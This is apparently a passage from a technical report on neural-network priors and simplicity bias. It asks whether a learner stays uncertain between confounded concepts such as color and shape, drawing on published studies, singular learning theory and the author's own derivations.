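The two-weight perceptron above shows how the proof works. Suppose the sizes of the weights are fixed, with the color weight larger, and only their signs vary. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs yes for three of the four objects. It outputs yes for two if only the color weight is positive, one if only the shape weight is positive, and none if neither is. The four sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different count, so each count has probability 1/4. Mingard and colleagues show that the possible counts are equally likely with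 any number of weights.

When every count of yes labels is equally likely, the probabilities of individual functions vary widely. With seven inputs, each count from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only one function always outputs no, so it has the full 1/128. Seven of the perceptron's functions output yes exactly once, and they share 1/128, for an average of 1/896 each. Many more functions output yes about half the time, so each of those has a far lower probability on average. In the paper's terms, the perceptron favors functions of low entropy, meaning functions whose labels are mostly yes or mostly no. This is also why "red or circle" was more probable than "red" in the small example. It is the only function there with three yes labels, while "red" and "circle" share the probability for two.

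The proof holds for any weight distribution with the required symmetry. Mingard and colleagues also prove that the preference for lopsided functions grows as ReLU layers are added, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. But lopsidedness is only a crude form of simplicity, since a string of alternating yes and no labels is not lopsided at all and still has a very short description. To test whether networks favor simplicity beyond lopsidedness, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network on target functions with equal numbers of yes and no labels. The network still tended to make more errors on new inputs when the target was more complex.

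If half of all the objects are red and half are circles, the color rule and the shape rule have the same entropy, so the proven part of the bias favors neither. Any preference between them must come from differences within the group of functions that have the same number of yes labels, and the evidence for such differences comes from sampling. In a hundred million draws from seven-input perceptrons, Mingard and colleagues often found that simpler functions were more common within such a group. This preference was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution than when they came from a bell curve.

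### Turning the bias up and down

Some property other than the measured bias toward simplicity could explain why trained networks behave as they do. Nobody could test this by removing the bias, because it barely changes in most designs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a design in which they could weaken it. They replaced ReLU units with tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, and varied the spread of the random weights. When the spread is small, similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers, and physicists call this the ordered regime. When the spread is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs.

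Mingard and colleagues used a network that again had seven yes-or-no inputs, but with ten layers of 40 units. They drew a hundred million random weight settings at each of several standard deviations from 1 to 8. The preference for simple functions weakened as the standard deviation increased. With ReLU units, the preference hardly changed, which agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues' finding that the choice of weight distribution made little difference.

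Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Yet random weights at that spread mostly produced complex functions, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability falls a little more slowly, say as 2^(−0.8K), the total at K = 120 is about a million times the total at K = 20 (own derivation).

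At a spread of 1, the measured totals were nearly flat. The preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) says only that the bias is strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions, while the published abstract says that it "exactly counteracts" this growth. The preprint's wording fits a nearly flat curve better.

These differences in the prior carried over to trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64, repeating this from 1,000 random starting points. When the target function was simple, networks with the narrower spread made far fewer errors. The function learned most often was usually simpler than the target for these networks and more complex for networks with the wider spread. When the target was very complex,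 both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

That last learner would be as uncertain about a new red circle as about a red square, so removing the preference for simplicity does not help identify ambiguous inputs. For the flag to be useful, the prior must be strong enough to make the learner confident about ordinary cases, but not so strong that the learner is also confident about the conflict inputs.

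### Predicting trained networks from the prior

The 2025 study also tested whether applying Bayes' rule to the measured prior could predict what training would produce. An exact calculation would need the posterior probability of every function, so the researchers simplified it in stages.

First, they averaged over all training sets of size m. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting all m examples. With 64 examples, this chance is about 61% for a function with one wrong label out of 128, and about 0.1% for a function with 13 (own derivation). Next, they grouped the functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity. For each complexity level, they found the five functions closest to the target, averaged those functions' chances of fitting the examples, and multiplied the result by the level's total prior probability. They then rescaled the products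 to sum to one, which gave a predicted posterior over complexity. The prediction changed little when they used one or fifty functions per level instead of five.

The prediction captured the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 random starting points and training sets, for three target functions, several training-set sizes, and both the narrow and the wide spread. The networks were trained with a variant of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors. The prior came from untrained networks and the likelihood from the data alone, so the match is good evidence that the prior still shapes a network after training. The match doesn't establish how closely gradient descent samples the exact posterior.

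For confounded concepts, the test has two limitations. First, it compares the complexity of the learned functions, not the functions themselves. If the color rule and the shape rule had the same Lempel-Ziv score, a network that always learned color and one that always learned shape would produce the same result. Second, the (1 − ε)^m factor assumes that training examples are drawn at random from all possible inputs, so that every function that differs from the target eventually misclassifies one. Red circles and blue squares fit both the color rule and the shape rule, so the prediction about the red square depends entirely on the prior.

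### From 128 inputs to photographs

The main advantage of studying a very small network, such as one with seven yes-or-no inputs, is that researchers can list everything it does, which nobody can do for an image classifier. Even if researchers define a function only by its yes-or-no labels on a thousand chosen images, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions, and repeats will be too rare to count.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated probabilities with a Gaussian process instead of by counting. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The network's architecture determines how strongly its outputs for two images are correlated, and these correlations can be used to estimate the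 probability of any labeling. The researchers drew 250 random settings of the weights of a four-layer convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, and recorded how each setting labeled 1,000 photographs. The estimated probability of a labeling varied over many orders of magnitude and fell as the labeling became more complex. Here they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image would change its label.

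The method depends on two approximations. The first treats real networks as infinitely wide. To check it, the researchers compared the Gaussian process with direct counts from a network with layers of 784 units and found close agreement, though they used only ten images of handwritten digits. The second converts the bell curve's continuous outputs into probabilities for yes-or-no labels. On sets of 1,000 images, two standard ways of doing this gave log-probabilities that differed by less than about 10%. For a labeling with a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, 10% of the logarithm is 30 bits, or a factor of about a billion (own derivation). An error that size hardly matters when probabilities span hundreds of bits, but it matters a great deal when a learner would be in doubt at a gap of 3 bits and not at 10.

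The results also depended somewhat on the assumed spread of the weights. With one choice of spread, the error limit the researchers calculated from the prior was higher for handwritten digits than for pictures of clothing, although the trained networks made more errors on clothing.

Mingard and colleagues also ran the tanh experiment on images, training networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. With a wider spread of weights or more layers, random networks produced more complex functions and trained networks were less accurate on new images. These systems were too large to calculate the likelihoods, so Mingard and colleagues rely on the resemblance to the seven-input results. They also expect much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the one present at the start. The image experiments are evidence for a bias toward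 simplicity in larger networks, but they don't measure the gap between two concepts in bits.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay, a common training technique, pulls a network's weights toward zero. In Bayesian terms, it corresponds to a prior that favors small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks, keeping the weights small is nearly the same as keeping the program they encode short.

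The proof is about looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. Its working memory grows with each step, so with suitable weights it can carry out any computation. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and lie within fixed limits. For each function f that such a network can compute, take the smallest possible sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power p. (With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay traditionally penalizes.) As f becomes more complex, the ratio between the two sides of this formula approaches 1:

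(smallest weight norm) / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

When every nonzero weight is as small as the rules allow, the left side counts the nonzero weights. The logarithm on the right appears because a program that describes the network must specify where each nonzero weight sits, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight if there are N of them. Musat also shows that a network can store a program in the pattern of its nonzero weights, at nearly the same number of bits per weight. A function whose shortest program takes 2²⁰ bits, about a million, would need roughly 52,000 nonzero weights.

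The result is exact only in the limit, which makes it too coarse to compare two similar concepts. By the formula, lengthening a million-bit program by 10 bits adds about half a weight, while a 1% error in the formula would be more than 500 weights (own derivation). The theorem does not bound the error at that size. It applies only to looped networks with fixed-precision weights, although Musat mentions a 2025 result by Jacot that links weight norm to the size of logical circuits in non-looped networks. It also does not establish whether training finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

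Musat shows that, as tasks become more complex, the best solution with the right amount of weight decay compresses the data about as well as the MAP estimate under a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)). This guarantee covers only the single best network. Even if training finds it, that network could, like any MAP estimate, follow the color rule and give no sign that the shape rule was almost as simple.

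A learner needs a full distribution over weights to keep both rules, and Musat's results on such distributions are negative but partial. They concern increasingly large looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output for any input. Neither case gives a sensible prior that favors short programs through small weights. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still produce a useful prior over programs in some other way, and contrasts these findings with earlier, more positive results for networks without loops.

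## Does that preference separate two concepts that are both simple?

The preference does not by itself separate two simple concepts, because a network can favor simple functions over random ones by many orders of magnitude and still give two simple functions nearly the same prior probability. The Zipf curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues matched to their seven-input network is an example (own derivation). The curve falls by 128 bits from the most common function to the rarest, but the functions at ranks 10 and 20 differ by only one bit, a factor of two. For two functions picked at random from the top thousand, the prior odds are below 9 to 1 about 89% of the time. A learner choosing between two such functions would usually be uncertain enough to meet the label criterion (a top label with probability below 90%).

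The calculation doesn't give the odds between color and shape, because they aren't random picks from a list. It shows only that a steep overall bias is compatible with almost any odds between two particular functions.

### Simple but improbable

The simplicity-bias bound doesn't determine the odds between two simple concepts either, because it only sets an upper limit on each one's probability. A prior based on random computer programs also sets a lower limit. If a function's shortest program is K bits long, random bits produce that program with probability 2^(−K), so the function has at least that probability. A neural network can't run arbitrary programs, so its prior lacks this lower limit.

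Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, measured how much this weakens the link between simplicity and probability. They took pairs of outputs from four sources: a simple string-processing machine, World Bank economic time series, folded RNA molecules and random polynomial curves. For each pair, they predicted that the simpler output would be more probable, and guessed when the complexities were equal. Guessing every time would score 50%. When they picked common outputs more often, the predictions were right 78% to 82% of the time. When they picked every output with equal chance, accuracy ranged from 63% to 80%. The lowest score was for the string machine, the only source they had sampled thoroughly. Alaskandarani and Dingle report that simple, improbable outputs appear in nearly every system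 with this kind of bias, including those in machine learning, though none of the four sources is a neural network.

In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, two folded RNA shapes have the same complexity score, yet one is about 560 times as probable as the other, a gap of 9 bits. The rarer shape has a short description, but it needs several isolated chemical bonds, which are hard to form.

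Perceptrons have blind spots of this kind too. "Red or circle, but not both" takes a few words to state, and no perceptron can compute it, even one with an adjustable threshold (own derivation). Suppose the perceptron adds r for red, c for circle and a constant b for every object, and answers yes if the total is above zero. A yes to red squares and blue circles requires r + b and c + b to be positive, so r + c + 2b is positive. A no to red circles and blue squares requires r + c + b and b to be zero or less, so the same sum is zero or less. The rule's prior probability is therefore exactly zero. (The supplement to *Generic predictions* offers two perceptron functions of similar complexity as an example of unequal probabilities, but the same argument rules out both.)

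### A case of perfect doubt

At the other extreme, a network can have a strong bias toward simplicity and still give two confounded concepts exactly equal support. The following proof was derived for this report.

Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The first number represents color (red is +1), the second represents shape (circle is +1), and the others represent irrelevant details such as the background. The training set contains every input whose first two numbers are equal, and the label is their shared value. "Copy the first number" and "copy the second number" both fit the training set perfectly, but they give opposite labels to every input whose first two numbers differ.

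The network is fully connected, meaning that each unit receives every output of the layer before it. It answers yes if its final output is positive and no if it is negative. Its weights, including any constants the units add, come independently from one distribution that is symmetric about zero. Three changes to the weights then leave their prior probability the same:

1. Exchange the first-layer weights on color with those on shape. The network now treats each input as the old network treated the input with its first two numbers swapped.
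2. Reverse the sign of all first-layer weights on the inputs, and of everything that feeds the final output. The network now gives the opposite of the old network's answer to the negated input.
3. Reverse the first-layer weights on the irrelevant numbers. This cancels the effect of the second change on those numbers.

Together, the three changes turn any network g into a partner network g′. If an input has color a, shape b and irrelevant details z, then

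g′(a, b, z) = −g(−b, −a, z)

For a red square, a is +1 and b is −1, so −b is +1 and −a is −1. The partner therefore sees the same red square and gives the opposite answer. For a training input, a and b are equal, so the formula refers to the training input with both signs reversed. If g labels that input correctly, g′ labels the original correctly too. Every network that fits the training set therefore has an equally probable partner that also fits it and disagrees about the red square. The model average is exactly 1/2, and the same holds for every other input whose first two numbers differ. (An output of exactly zero, if one can occur, has to count as half a yes.)

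The proof works for any number of layers, any width and any type of unit. It doesn't depend on how strongly the network favors simple functions, so even a range of 39 orders of magnitude would leave the answer at 1/2. It also holds with random labeling errors, provided the learner's model assumes errors are equally likely in both directions and the observed labels keep the symmetry.

The model average can be 1/2 even when neither concept has a large share of the posterior. For example, a learner that gave every fitting function equal weight would answer 1/2, with almost all its probability on functions that follow no sensible rule. The symmetry shows only that the two concepts have equal shares. In the earlier two-input perceptron, this coding gave each concept half of the posterior. In a larger network, mixed rules take some of the probability, and someone would have to measure how much.

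Coding the inputs as 0 and 1 breaks the proof, because changing a 0 to a 1 is not a change of sign. Exchanging color and shape still works, so red squares and blue circles still get the same answer, but that answer need not be 1/2. It was 3/4 in the earlier perceptron example, where "red or circle" had half the posterior. The proof also does not cover convolutional networks, because they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so exchanging two pixels does not generally correspond to exchanging two weights.

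### How a stronger signal breaks the tie

Suppose the two-input perceptron receives color as +α or −α, while shape is still +1 or −1. Each rule still copies the sign of one number, so both are as short as before, but swapping the weights no longer cancels the effect of swapping the inputs.

The perceptron follows color if α times the color weight is larger in magnitude than the shape weight. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, the prior probability of this is exactly (2/π) arctan α (own derivation). The posterior probability is the same, because half of the color-following settings fit the training examples and so do half of the shape-following ones.

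Repeating a signal has the same effect as strengthening it. If k pixels all carry the color signal and each has its own weight, the spread of their summed weights is √k times that of a single weight. A hundred pixels therefore have the same effect as one pixel with a signal ten times as strong.

| Strength of color relative to shape | Equivalent number of color pixels | Posterior share of the color rule | Gap (bits) |
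|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 70.5% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 84.4% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 93.7% | 3.9 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 99.0% | 6.6 |

The learner stops meeting the label criterion when color is about 6.3 times as strong as shape, or fills about 40 pixels for every one that shape fills. It stops meeting the rival criterion, which has a 1% threshold, at a ratio of about 64. The change is gradual, and a moderate difference in strength leaves a lot of doubt.

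Adding a hidden layer hardly changes these figures. For an infinitely wide layer of ReLU units with no constant terms, the Gaussian-process formula gives the color rule's label a probability of 71.2% at a ratio of 2 and 93.8% at a ratio of 10 (own derivation). Real images are harder to analyze because an object's shape depends on more than one pixel.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found a similar effect in trained networks. They call a feature more available when a network can extract it more easily, and they varied availability separately from how well the feature predicts the label. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape indicated the label 90% of the time. The rules "go by the circle's color" and "go by the square's color" are about equally long, but ResNet-18, a standard image network,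 relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the larger shape had four times the availability, the network could favor it even when its color predicted the label less well than the smaller shape's color did.

With numerical inputs instead of images, Hermann and colleagues found that the preference for the stronger signal grew with depth. Linear models showed little of it, unlike the perceptron in the table, which is also linear. But the study's two features often disagreed in the training data, so a linear model could learn from the examples how much weight to give each. When the features are completely confounded, the examples can't correct the prior in this way. The experiments also measured what training produced, so they don't show how much posterior probability the smaller shape would have kept.

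### Networks trained on equal and unequal features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested both equally simple features and unequally simple ones. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because the positive examples all lie on one side and the negative ones on the other. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces and seven bands need six.

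Shah and colleagues' MS-5 data contain only five-band features. LMS-5 combines one linear feature with many five-band ones, and LMS-7 combines one linear feature with many seven-band ones. The inputs usually had 50 features, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples and tested the network again.

On the LMS data, the networks used only the linear feature. Shuffling it reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling all the slab features together had no effect. The networks' raw outputs also stayed essentially the same when the slab features were shuffled, so they were just as confident when those features contradicted the linear one. This held with as many as 249 slab features, and with different optimizers and types of unit. The networks could learn the slab features well once the linear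 feature was removed.

Shah and colleagues got the same result with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four modern image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

On the MS-5 data, where all the features are equally simple, separately trained networks relied on different features, depending on their random starting weights. For this test, Shah and colleagues kept the training set small enough that a single network reached only about 75% accuracy on new examples. Combining five networks into an ensemble raised accuracy by about 15%, and combining ten raised it by about 20%.

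MS-5 resembles the symmetric case above. Its features are interchangeable, so the exact posterior would favor one over another only because of chance differences in the training sample. The variation among the networks reflects that tie, although a single network may not show it. But the improvement in accuracy was measured on ordinary test examples, so it doesn't show how uncertain the ensembles would be when features conflict.

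The comparison test with unequal features used a noisy version of LMS-7. In half the examples, the linear value was unrelated to the label, so the linear feature alone could reach only 75% accuracy, while every seven-band feature still predicted the label perfectly. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Each network relied on the linear feature, and they all misclassified the same examples.

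The linear feature in that test was noisy, so the concepts were not confounded, and a short-description prior may not explain the result. In a related experiment, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the 40,000 examples. The networks still relied on it, and they fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of the training labels but only about 95% of the test labels, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Listing the labels of the 4,000 uninformative examples takes about 4,000 bits (own derivation). A seven-band rule should take far fewer, so a learner that simply preferred short descriptions would have switched to that rule. Either the networks' own prior heavily penalizes slab features, or training did not follow the posterior.

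Shah and colleagues prove that, for a simplified dataset with one linear and one three-band feature, gradient descent gives the linear feature much larger weights in a network with one hidden layer. They also started some networks from weights that already used seven-band features. Once a linear feature was available, these networks relied less on the seven-band features, and those that started halfway between random and pretrained weights ended up using only the linear feature. Both findings describe how training proceeds, so neither gives the prior odds.

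### Color, shape and the volume of weights

Scimeca and colleagues came closer to the red-square problem, because their images completely confounded natural features such as color and shape. They used three labels and repeated each experiment from ten random starting points. Two of their three kinds of network preferred color almost exclusively. The third, a 20-layer ResNet, also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed color as a cue, scale took its place.

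With photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but no cue dominated. The three cues together didn't account for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched images, which suggests that they also used a cue nobody had labeled.

To estimate each cue's complexity, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label images by that cue with less than 1% error on the training set. Color needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest size they tried. This order matches the ResNet's order of preference.

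Even at one bit per parameter, the prior would favor color over shape by 16,400 bits, and no practical alarm would detect the shape rule (own derivation). But a parameter count is a poor measure of prior probability. It includes everything a small network needs to recognize shapes, and random weights in a large network may already supply part of that. It also depends on the architecture and the 1% threshold.

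Scimeca and colleagues also used two indirect measures to compare how much of the weight space holds networks that follow each cue. First, they trained networks to follow a chosen cue, disturbed the weights, and retrained the networks on the confounded images. Color-following networks still followed color after large disturbances, while the others drifted toward color. Shape-following networks withstood larger disturbances than scale-following ones, which reverses the order of shape and scale in the other two comparisons. Second, they joined pairs of networks by paths through weight space along which every network still fitted the confounded images. On the path from a color network to an orientation network, the networks followed color until near the orientation end.

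Both measures support the claim that color-following weights are more abundant, but they measure distances, and a prior probability depends on volume. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has 2^3,876 times the volume (own derivation). A region can also be long in one direction and extremely thin in the others. The first measure also depends on the training method, since it records where retraining leads. The experiments give a plausible ranking of the cues but not the odds between them.

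The ranking might not hold for every network. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) measured how accurately several kinds of model could tell pairs of image classes apart. Which pairs were hard depended partly on the model, and the distance between the two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation. This is a reason not to assume that color and shape have the same odds in every architecture, although accuracy is not the same as prior probability.

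### Recent tests with conflicting cues

Recent studies of color, shape and texture mostly start from networks already trained on ordinary photographs. In the standard cue-conflict test, introduced by Geirhos and colleagues, an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the network's answer shows which cue it followed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond (2026)* describes the benchmark as 1,280 images made from 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The benchmark's score is the share of shape answers among answers that match either cue. The study also found images in which the shape and texture cues were poorly separated.

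Such a test has conflict inputs but lacks the confounded training set. Ordinary photographs may contain many examples that favor texture or shape, so a network's choice can reflect its data as well as its prior.

The tests again show how much a signal's extent matters. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture (2025)* argues that the test images favor texture because it covers more of the image than shape does. The textures also retain some color and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may not depend on texture alone. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression (2026)* adds that a network can encode shape in its intermediate layers even when texture determines its answer. A single network may therefore contain the information needed to flag an ambiguous concept, even though its output doesn't use that information.

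*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK (2026)* measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to how very wide networks learn. A shortcut's availability rose with its correlation with the true label. When a dataset contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned after another. A low score would therefore be weak evidence that no rival concept exists.

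### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have directly measured the prior odds between two natural confounded concepts, such as color and shape, in a large network. The closest method is in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025). It moves a trained network's weights in random directions until the network's behavior has changed by a set amount. From the distances moved, it estimates the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the region around that network. One could apply the method to a network that follows color and another that follows shape, then compare the two probabilities.

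For the small language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose put this probability at about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. Distinguishing a 3-bit gap from a 10-bit gap in a number that large would require a precision of about six parts in a billion (own derivation). The simplest version of their method usually gives an estimate that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few rare directions contain most of the volume. Searching the flatter directions more heavily improves the estimate, but the result is often still only a lower bound, and the ratio of two probabilities can't be calculated from a lower bound on each.

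The method also measures one region around one network, whereas a concept's prior probability is the total over all regions where networks follow that concept. Color might have one very large region and shape many small ones.

However, one could estimate the odds without computing either total, by drawing independent samples from the posterior over weights and counting how many follow color and how many follow shape on the conflict inputs. If the gap were 10 bits, only about one sample in a thousand would follow shape, so even a rough estimate would take several thousand samples.

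## Does more data of the same kind make the posterior more confident?

If two fixed rules agree on every training example, the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds, however much data of the same kind is added. But a concept in a neural network is a large set of weight settings, and some fit the data better than others. For example, some settings follow color almost perfectly but mislabel a very dark red circle. New examples keep ruling out such settings, and may rule out more of them for one concept than for the other. The odds between the concepts can then keep changing, even if the best settings for each fit equally well.

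In a toy model (own derivation), more data of the same kind shifts the odds further toward the simpler concept. Suppose a network follows color if one weight has a particular value, and follows shape if two other weights do. In ordinary statistical problems, n examples determine each such weight to within about 1/√n of its correct value. With 100 examples, that range is about a tenth, so roughly a tenth of the color settings remain plausible, but only a hundredth of the shape settings. With 10,000 examples, the fractions are 1/100 and 1/10,000. The data therefore multiply the odds in favor of color by about 10 after 100 examples, and by about 100 after 10,000.

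### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, extends this calculation to models in which many weight settings make the same predictions. Its central quantity is the free energy, F. To find it, one averages the likelihood of the data over all the weight settings, weighted by the prior, and takes the negative logarithm. A low free energy means that the settings, taken together, gave the observed labels a high probability. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives this formula for large n:

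F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example at the best weight setting, where the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct label. The first term is the total loss, so it grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The second term is the cost of finding weights that fit well. The learning coefficient, λ, says how fast the volume of well-fitting weights shrinks as the permitted error shrinks. If the permitted error per example is ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With n examples, the posterior tolerates an error of about 1/n, so the remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n. In the toy model, every weight that the data pin down adds ½ to λ. For a regular model, in which each weight setting makes different predictions and every weight matters, Watanabe shows that λ is half the number of weights. Redundant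 weights make it lower. (The full formula also includes a smaller term, −(m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and a random remainder that doesn't grow with n.)

One can apply the formula separately to different regions of the weights, as Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) do in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The posterior odds between two regions are e raised to the difference between their free energies. If the color region and the shape region have the same best loss, the nL terms cancel, which leaves

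odds of color to shape ≈ C × n^(λ_shape − λ_color)

The constant C includes the prior odds, and the formula ignores the log log term. Each doubling of the data adds λ_shape − λ_color bits to the gap. If that difference is 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises n^0.5 from 10 to 100, as in the toy model. If the odds were even at 100 examples, the learner would stop meeting the label criterion at about 8,100 examples and the rival criterion at about 980,000 (own derivation).

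A difference of 0.5 is only an illustration. In a network with millions of weights, the coefficients could easily differ by 50, and the same increase in data would then multiply the odds by 10¹⁰⁰. No one appears to have measured the difference for color and shape.

The theorem assumes that the best-fitting weights lie inside a bounded region. A network that outputs probabilities can break this assumption when the labels contain no mistakes, because enlarging the weights always makes the network more confident and lowers its loss slightly. A few labeling mistakes remove the problem. The theorem also assumes that all the best-fitting settings of the weights make the same predictions. The color and shape rules meet this condition because they agree on every input that occurs in training.

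The requirement that n be large is harder to check. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* states that the formula is exact in the limit, but that its errors on a finite dataset could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. So for a large image network, the power law gives us reason to expect the odds to move, but it is a poor guide to how far they have moved after a given number of examples.

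### Sampling a small network

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough to sample. The network takes in six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them to two, and outputs an estimate of the original six. Each input has two weights that define a point in the plane, and in the solutions that matter most, these points form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and ignores the sixth. A hexagon represents all six, so its loss is lower (0.048 instead of 0.069). But a hexagon also requires fixing three more parameters, each of which adds ½ to the learning coefficient, raising it from 7 to 8.5.

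The formula predicts that the pentagon region has more of the posterior below about 600 examples and the hexagon region has more above that. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the change between 600 and 700 examples. The agreement is good for a formula about infinite data, but the network had only 18 parameters, and the samples became hard to classify below about 400 examples.

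Here the additional data favored the more complex solution, because the hexagon's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n while its extra complexity penalty grows only with log n. Confounded concepts have no difference in loss, so only the complexity term remains. If the two polygons had fitted equally well, the odds in favor of the pentagon would have grown a thousandfold between 100 and 10,000 examples (own derivation).

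### Why Young's corollary allows this

Young proves that under a condition called exact unidentifiability, more data from the training distribution never reduce the expected epistemic uncertainty about a conflict input. This seems to contradict the claim that more data of the same kind make the posterior more confident.

The proof expresses the value of a new example as the information it gives about which concept is right, minus the information it would still give to a learner who already knew the label of the conflict input. Under exact unidentifiability, the first term is zero. The second can't be negative, so the uncertainty stays the same or rises.

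Epistemic uncertainty can rise with more data, as a simple case with colored shapes shows (own derivation). Suppose the learner thinks that either color or shape determines the label, with equal probability, but doesn't know which color or which shape is labeled yes. Before it sees any labels, a red square is equally likely to be a yes or a no under both concepts, so learning which concept is right would not help predict its label. Once a red circle is labeled yes, the color concept implies a yes for the red square and the shape concept implies a no. The epistemic uncertainty about the red square has risen from zero to one bit, and further red circles and blue squares don't change it. In Young's own example, which uses smooth random curves, the rise is much smaller, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples goes from 2 to 32.

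The two results are compatible because they assume different things. Exact unidentifiability means that both concepts give the next training label the same probability, whatever the earlier labels were. That probability is an average over all the concept's settings. The power law assumes only that the *best* settings of each concept fit equally well.

In the earlier example, the families "one of eight colors earns a yes" and "one of two shapes earns a yes" each contained a perfect rule, but the labels shifted the odds toward shape because they ruled out more of the color family. In discrete families like these, the data soon eliminate every wrong rule and the odds stop changing. With continuous weights, some slightly wrong settings always remain, so the odds can keep changing indefinitely.

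This drift is real evidence under the learner's prior. In the toy model, a randomly drawn shape-following network would closely match 10,000 labels only about one time in 10,000, while a color-following network would do so about one time in 100.

The symmetric network described earlier satisfies Young's condition. Each of its color-following settings has an equally probable shape-following partner that gives the same outputs on the training inputs, so the odds between color and shape stay even. If a network receives color as a stronger signal, its color-following settings have no exact partners, and the odds may drift.

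### Does the simpler concept gain?

The formula favors the concept with the lower learning coefficient, which need not be the simpler one. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, makes this objection with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is that f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant function is the simplest, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient. x⁴ requires only that θ₁ have a particular nonzero value, so the other parameters can vary in many directions without changing the function. The posterior would then favor x⁴, even though it is more complex.

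The example doesn't quite work as stated (own derivation). If all the data come from x = 1, adjusting θ₁ can correct any error, and the learning coefficient is ½ near every solution. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish the five functions, the coefficient is 5/2 whichever function is true. Only the multiplicity m differs, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, which favors x⁴ through the smaller log log term. Skalse's general point still stands, because a small change repairs the example. If each product is replaced with a power of a single parameter (a square for x³, and so on up to a fifth power for the constant term), the coefficient for x⁴ is 0.4 lower than the coefficient for the constant.

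In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's coauthors, agreed that such models exist. He replied that the learning coefficient measures how much more information it takes to refine an almost correct weight setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure how complex a function is in itself. The share of the prior that a region occupies affects only the constant in the formula.

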